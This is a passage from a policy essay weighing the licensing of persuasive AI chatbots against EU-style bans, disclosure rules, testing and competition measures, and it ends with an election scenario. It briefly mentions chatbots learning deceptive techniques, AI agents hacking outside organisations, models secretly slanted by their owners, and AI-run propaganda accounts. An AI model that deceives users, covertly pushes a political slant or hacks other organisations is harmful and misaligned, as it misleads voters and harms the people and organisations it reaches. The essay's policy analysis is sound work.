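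Missouri did not license chatbots, so Attorney General Andrew Bailey could demand documents and threaten a lawsuit, but the chatbots stayed available. If they had needed a state licence, he could have made the same complaint at renewal without having to prove that anyone was deceived.

### How a security power could reach persuasion

No public evidence suggests that the American release controls targeted public opinion, but critics fear that they could. The James Madison Institute warns that a well-meant "choke point" will become a tool of political power for later administrations. Conner cites no example of officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release, but he finds such demands easy to imagine given the administration's record of pressuring critics and its procurement order against "woke AI".

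The government could fairly easily apply its existing powers to very persuasive models. Foreign military intelligence services run propaganda campaigns, so an official could write that such a model risked being diverted to them, as with a model good at hacking. The letter of 12 June gave no more detail than that. The company would again be unable to check users' nationality, so Americans would lose access to the model too.

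The terms for getting the model back could affect political speech even more. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique, but it also flags more harmless requests from programmers. A classifier that stopped a chatbot from persuading people too well would also flag harmless requests, such as a student's request for a debate speech or a campaign volunteer's request for a leaflet. Users would see the refusal but couldn't tell that an official had asked for it.

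If the threshold were secret, an official could also choose a test that put a disliked company's model over it, because published persuasion tests rank the same models in very different orders. Early access would also matter more. Conner imagines the government clearing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. If the model's special ability were persuasion, early access would help the favoured party win over voters.

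The courts might be too slow to help. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, whereas ABC waited 99 days for an injunction after suing over its station licences. A government could hold a chatbot back for the last weeks of a campaign and approve it before any judge ruled.

### Whether a statute would narrow the discretion

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's later legislative proposal follows the same approach. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. Each of these safeguards would have changed the events of June. For example, if the law had required officials to state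 their evidence, Anthropic could have responded before the shutdown with tests of weaker models.

But a statute would also remove the main legal weakness of the present arrangement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize any agency power of great economic or political importance. A licensing law would provide that authorization, along with a budget and staff, and later administrations would inherit all three. Ending the licensing system would then require a new law, whereas India's ministry was able to abandon its advisory in two weeks.

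How much discretion a licensing statute gives officials depends on the grounds it allows. A law limited to cyberattacks and weapons, with public criteria and the burden of proof on the government, would leave officials less discretion than they have now. If the law also covered "undue influence on public opinion", officials could object openly to a model's persuasive effect, without disguising the objection as a concern about foreign espionage. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of trained models, even though it is unclear whether the models are speech.

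A narrow law would also have to restrict the government's other powers. The executive order disclaimed licensing, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence under a different law. Congress could forbid a new AI agency to consider political content, but an administration could use export controls instead unless the ban covered them too.

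## Ways to regulate AI persuasion without a licence

Instead of licensing persuasive AI, a legislature can ban certain conduct, make companies disclose who is behind a message, impose duties once a chatbot is in use, or make it easier for people to turn to other sources. The European Union already does some of each.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. Someone must market or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause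 significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot could break the ban without anyone intending the manipulation, for example if it learned deceptive techniques from its training data and its developer had not taken suitable precautions. The Act's exemption for free open-source systems does not apply to banned practices.

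The ban is much easier to apply to a chatbot that defrauds a pensioner than to one that misleads a voter. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and add that wider harm to society may compound these. If a chatbot tricks a voter into switching parties, the voter has suffered none of these four harms. A regulator could reply that the guidelines name elections as a setting where false answers may have serious consequences, but no court has settled the question. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing them significant harm.

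The guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion, meaning open argument with accurate information that leaves people free to judge for themselves. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover the use of many facts to persuade, which seems to give AI much of its persuasive power. The ban may not even make the models it does cover less persuasive, since Google DeepMind's experiments found that manipulative tactics did not significantly increase a model's effect on policy opinions. Boine (2025) argues in *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* that the ban is under-inclusive because lawmakers made flawed assumptions about human rationality. That may be right about emotional manipulation, but a ban on every effective way to influence voters would also ban good arguments.

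Terms such as "significant" and "manipulative" give officials some discretion, but officials still have to prove every condition. The Commission also tells them to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban for ChatGPT and any other system whose provider also built the underlying model (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Office sent its first requests for information, under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the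 use of their models; she did not list manipulation (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026).

### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. The provider of such a system must assess and reduce its risks, keep records and allow for human oversight before putting it on the market. The provider carries out the assessment itself and does not have to wait for official approval. Tools that voters never encounter, such as software for organising a campaign's volunteers, fall outside the category.

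Whether a system belongs in the category depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A party's campaign chatbot would qualify, but ChatGPT would not, even if many people ask it how to vote, because OpenAI offers it for general use. European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) repeats the organisation's earlier finding that the Act seems to protect elections too weakly, because it is very difficult to bring any AI application into the category. The criticism is fair, since a slanted general assistant could plausibly change more votes than a campaign's chatbot.

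The high-risk rules for elections are also not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late (European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025)). Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gave Brussels more time. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, before the rules apply.

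### Labels and sponsors

Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to label it. These rules require very little judgement from officials, who don't have to decide whether the content is fair. But labels do little against persuasion, since people who know they are talking to an AI are no harder to persuade.

Labels could do more against fake accounts if the people running those accounts complied. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) describes an investigation of 354 TikTok accounts that used AI agents to publish more than 43,000 posts, most of them AI-generated. The posts drew about 4.5 billion views. TikTok had labelled less than 1.4% of the relevant content as AI-generated, and more than half carried no label. The investigation predates the EU duty, but a propagandist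 using a false name is unlikely to start labelling posts because a new law requires it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to identify their sponsor and explain any targeting, including the use of AI. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for that purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions.

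The regulation would probably cover a chatbot that a party pays for, but not an ordinary assistant's answer to a user's question. Its limits on targeting also do little about AI persuasion, because personalised arguments are barely more persuasive than others. Although officials had not banned any advertisements, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU, complaining that the rules were unworkable. Small parties therefore lost a cheap way to reach voters.

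American stations already have to name anyone who pays them to air something, and lawmakers could apply a similar rule to whoever instructs a chatbot. If an operator had told its chatbot to argue for a candidate or a policy, the chatbot would have to say so at the start of the conversation and name the operator. This would expose a hidden instruction on a website that claims to offer neutral advice, but it would miss a slant that came from training and that nobody had ordered.

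Such a rule would be more likely to survive in American courts than a limit on persuasion. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court upheld a requirement to disclose campaign donors. But it protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), so the rule should apply to paid campaigns and large services, but not to a citizen who sets up a chatbot to argue about a local road.

### Testing, access and liability

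Testing after release suits chatbots because their answers keep changing. According to Şimşek, Britain's AI Security Institute found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. Before that year's European elections, chatbots from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly gave wrong polling dates and voting instructions. An independent tester could find such errors in an afternoon, and no party could reasonably object to correcting them.

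Political slant is harder to test for, but publishing the results avoids the worst problem with a legal threshold, which is that tests disagree. If no system has to reach a set score, several testers can publish conflicting scores and explain their methods, as car reviewers do. The state then only chooses which testers get access, and it can reduce that discretion by admitting any qualified university.

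Once the Digital Services Act's duty to share data applies to ChatGPT's search function, researchers could compare the answers that different groups of users receive, which test accounts cannot fully show. They might still miss a deliberate order to slant the answers, because the order would be in a company memo or a training guideline. Employees are more likely to know about such an order, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them to report violations. It also takes complaints from the public.

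Lawmakers could also require companies to report political incidents within a few days. The definition of an incident would have to be narrow. It could cover, for example, an unauthorised change to a model's political instructions, like the one xAI blamed for Grok's replies about South Africa, or a covert campaign that the company had caught using its model. If companies had to report every answer that "undermined trust in the election", they would have to guess what the government considered harmful, and officials would receive a running list of political speech.

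Liability for deception works best against false statements by the company itself. If a developer advertises its model as neutral after ordering engineers to favour one party, a consumer authority can compare the advertisement with the order. Missouri's complaint about the ranking of presidents shows how an official can apply the same law too broadly, so a statute should require evidence of a false statement about how the company built or instructed the model, rather than just a disputed answer. Private lawsuits would add little. People can claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, for instance, for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being persuaded to vote a particular way.

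### Competition, choice and the press

None of these duties reduces a dominant assistant's share of political conversations. Competition authorities can block a merger between two chatbot companies, or stop a phone maker from locking users into its own assistant. Neither step requires them to review the assistants' answers, so they have little room to punish a viewpoint. But competition law generally lets a company grow large by being popular, so one assistant could still dominate.

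A choice screen, which asks the owner of a new phone to pick an assistant from a list, would help smaller companies. Making it easy to move saved conversations to a rival would help more, because people are reluctant to leave an assistant that has stored information about them. Some users would choose an assistant whose answers match their opinions, so more choice might spread influence among more companies without exposing people to other views.

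Support for independent journalism would give people another place to check an AI system's answers. Şimşek reports that people are nearly twice as likely to click through to a source when Google does not show an AI summary, and that publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40% within three years. Şimşek suggests subsidies, a levy, and requirements that AI services link to news sources or make them more visible.

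These measures give the state different degrees of control. A duty to link to whatever source the model used is neutral, but a duty to promote "reliable" outlets requires somebody to decide which outlets are reliable. A government can also use subsidies to reward friendly newspapers. A formula based on the number of reporters a newsroom employs would be harder to abuse, though it would favour large publishers.

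### Wheeler's standards and the case for a gate

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, argues in his Brookings essay that Altman's 2023 plan for an agency, safety standards and licences was "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the agency and the standards but drop the licences. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Wheeler writes that broadcasters were originally supposed to provide diversity, competition and fairness in return for their licences, but the industry got those duties weakened or removed while keeping its protection from competitors.

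His standards would regulate the effects of AI systems, much as a building code requires a house to withstand an earthquake but does not tell the carpenter how to drive a nail. Companies, officials and civil society would draft the standards together, and the agency would approve and enforce them. The standards would apply to every provider, including those that use freely available models, whereas Altman's licence would have covered only the most capable systems.

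Standards that limit a harmful effect work well where people agree on the harm, as with fraud or contaminated food. Political persuasion changes people's minds, and a standard that limited that effect would have the same fault as a licence that did. The parts worth borrowing are therefore procedural duties, such as keeping records of political instructions, naming sponsors and submitting to outside tests.

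Supporters of licensing can reply that such duties come too late, since a fine after an election does not change the result. Gary Marcus told the senators in 2023 that somebody should look at a system before a company introduces it to a hundred million people. Events since then give him some support, as ChatGPT will have been on the market for more than four years when its duties under the Digital Services Act begin.

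But a check at launch would also have missed a lot. An official who approved ChatGPT in November 2022 would have examined a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, and the fault in Grok came from an instruction changed long after launch. A check before launch is most valuable when the harm is immediate and irreversible, as when a model gives someone a working recipe for a weapon. A slanted assistant has to talk to very many people before it can sway an election, so testers have time to find the slant if they test often during the campaign.

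The state can also have the power to restrict a model in an emergency without requiring a licence beforehand. Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to restrict access needs the same limits as a power to withdraw a licence.

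### The least dangerous licence

A defender of licensing who accepted all these objections could still propose a much weaker licence. It would apply to any chatbot that a tenth of the population uses each month, regardless of what it says or how persuasive it is. The company would submit its system prompts, its training guidelines on political subjects and the results of outside tests. A regulator independent of ministers would check that these documents were complete and true, but would have no power to judge the chatbot's answers.

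If the regulator did nothing for 30 days, the company would get its licence automatically, whereas official silence usually leaves an applicant without one. To refuse a licence, the regulator would have to go to court and prove that the company had withheld or falsified something, much as *Freedman* required of film censors. The court would have to rule within 14 days, and an existing service would stay available until the ruling. At renewal, the regulator would check the documents in the same way but would not review what the chatbot had said since the last check.

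Suppose a government faces an election in 40 days. When users ask about the government's tax plan, a popular chatbot answers that most independent forecasters expect it to widen the deficit. The finance minister calls this propaganda. The company that runs the chatbot has just applied to renew its licence, which expires in 30 days.

Under an ordinary licence, the service would become unlawful ten days before the vote if the regulator did nothing, and the company might decide that one sentence about the deficit was not worth the risk. The restricted licence would instead renew by default.

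A determined government would therefore claim that the company's file is incomplete. On day 29, the regulator writes that the company seems to have left out an instruction about economic questions, and asks for more documents. If the request restarts the 30-day deadline and the company takes five days to answer, the regulator has until day 64, 24 days after the election. The statute would have to forbid such restarts and keep the old licence in force meanwhile. The regulator would then have to sue by day 30, and even if the court took its full 14 days, the chatbot would still be giving the same answer on polling day.

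The restricted licence protects the service but leaves the company under pressure. In the last ten days of the campaign, the press would report that the regulator had accused a chatbot of hiding its instructions. Like a television station, the company would have to weigh a single answer against a small risk to a very valuable licence. It would lose almost nothing by telling the model to leave out the forecasters, and few users would notice.

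Now suppose the accusation is true, and the company's owner secretly made the model exaggerate the deficit. The same safeguards keep the misleading chatbot running until day 44, four days after the vote. Licensing then acts too late, which was the objection to regulating without prior approval. Lawmakers could let the regulator suspend the service before the court rules, but the government in the first version of the story would use that power too.

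An ordinary disclosure law would work about as well in both versions. The regulator could find the same hidden order and ask the same court for an injunction on the same day. The restricted licence would only add a rule making a large chatbot unlawful from the start if its company had filed nothing, and a disclosure law could achieve that by fining any company that failed to file.
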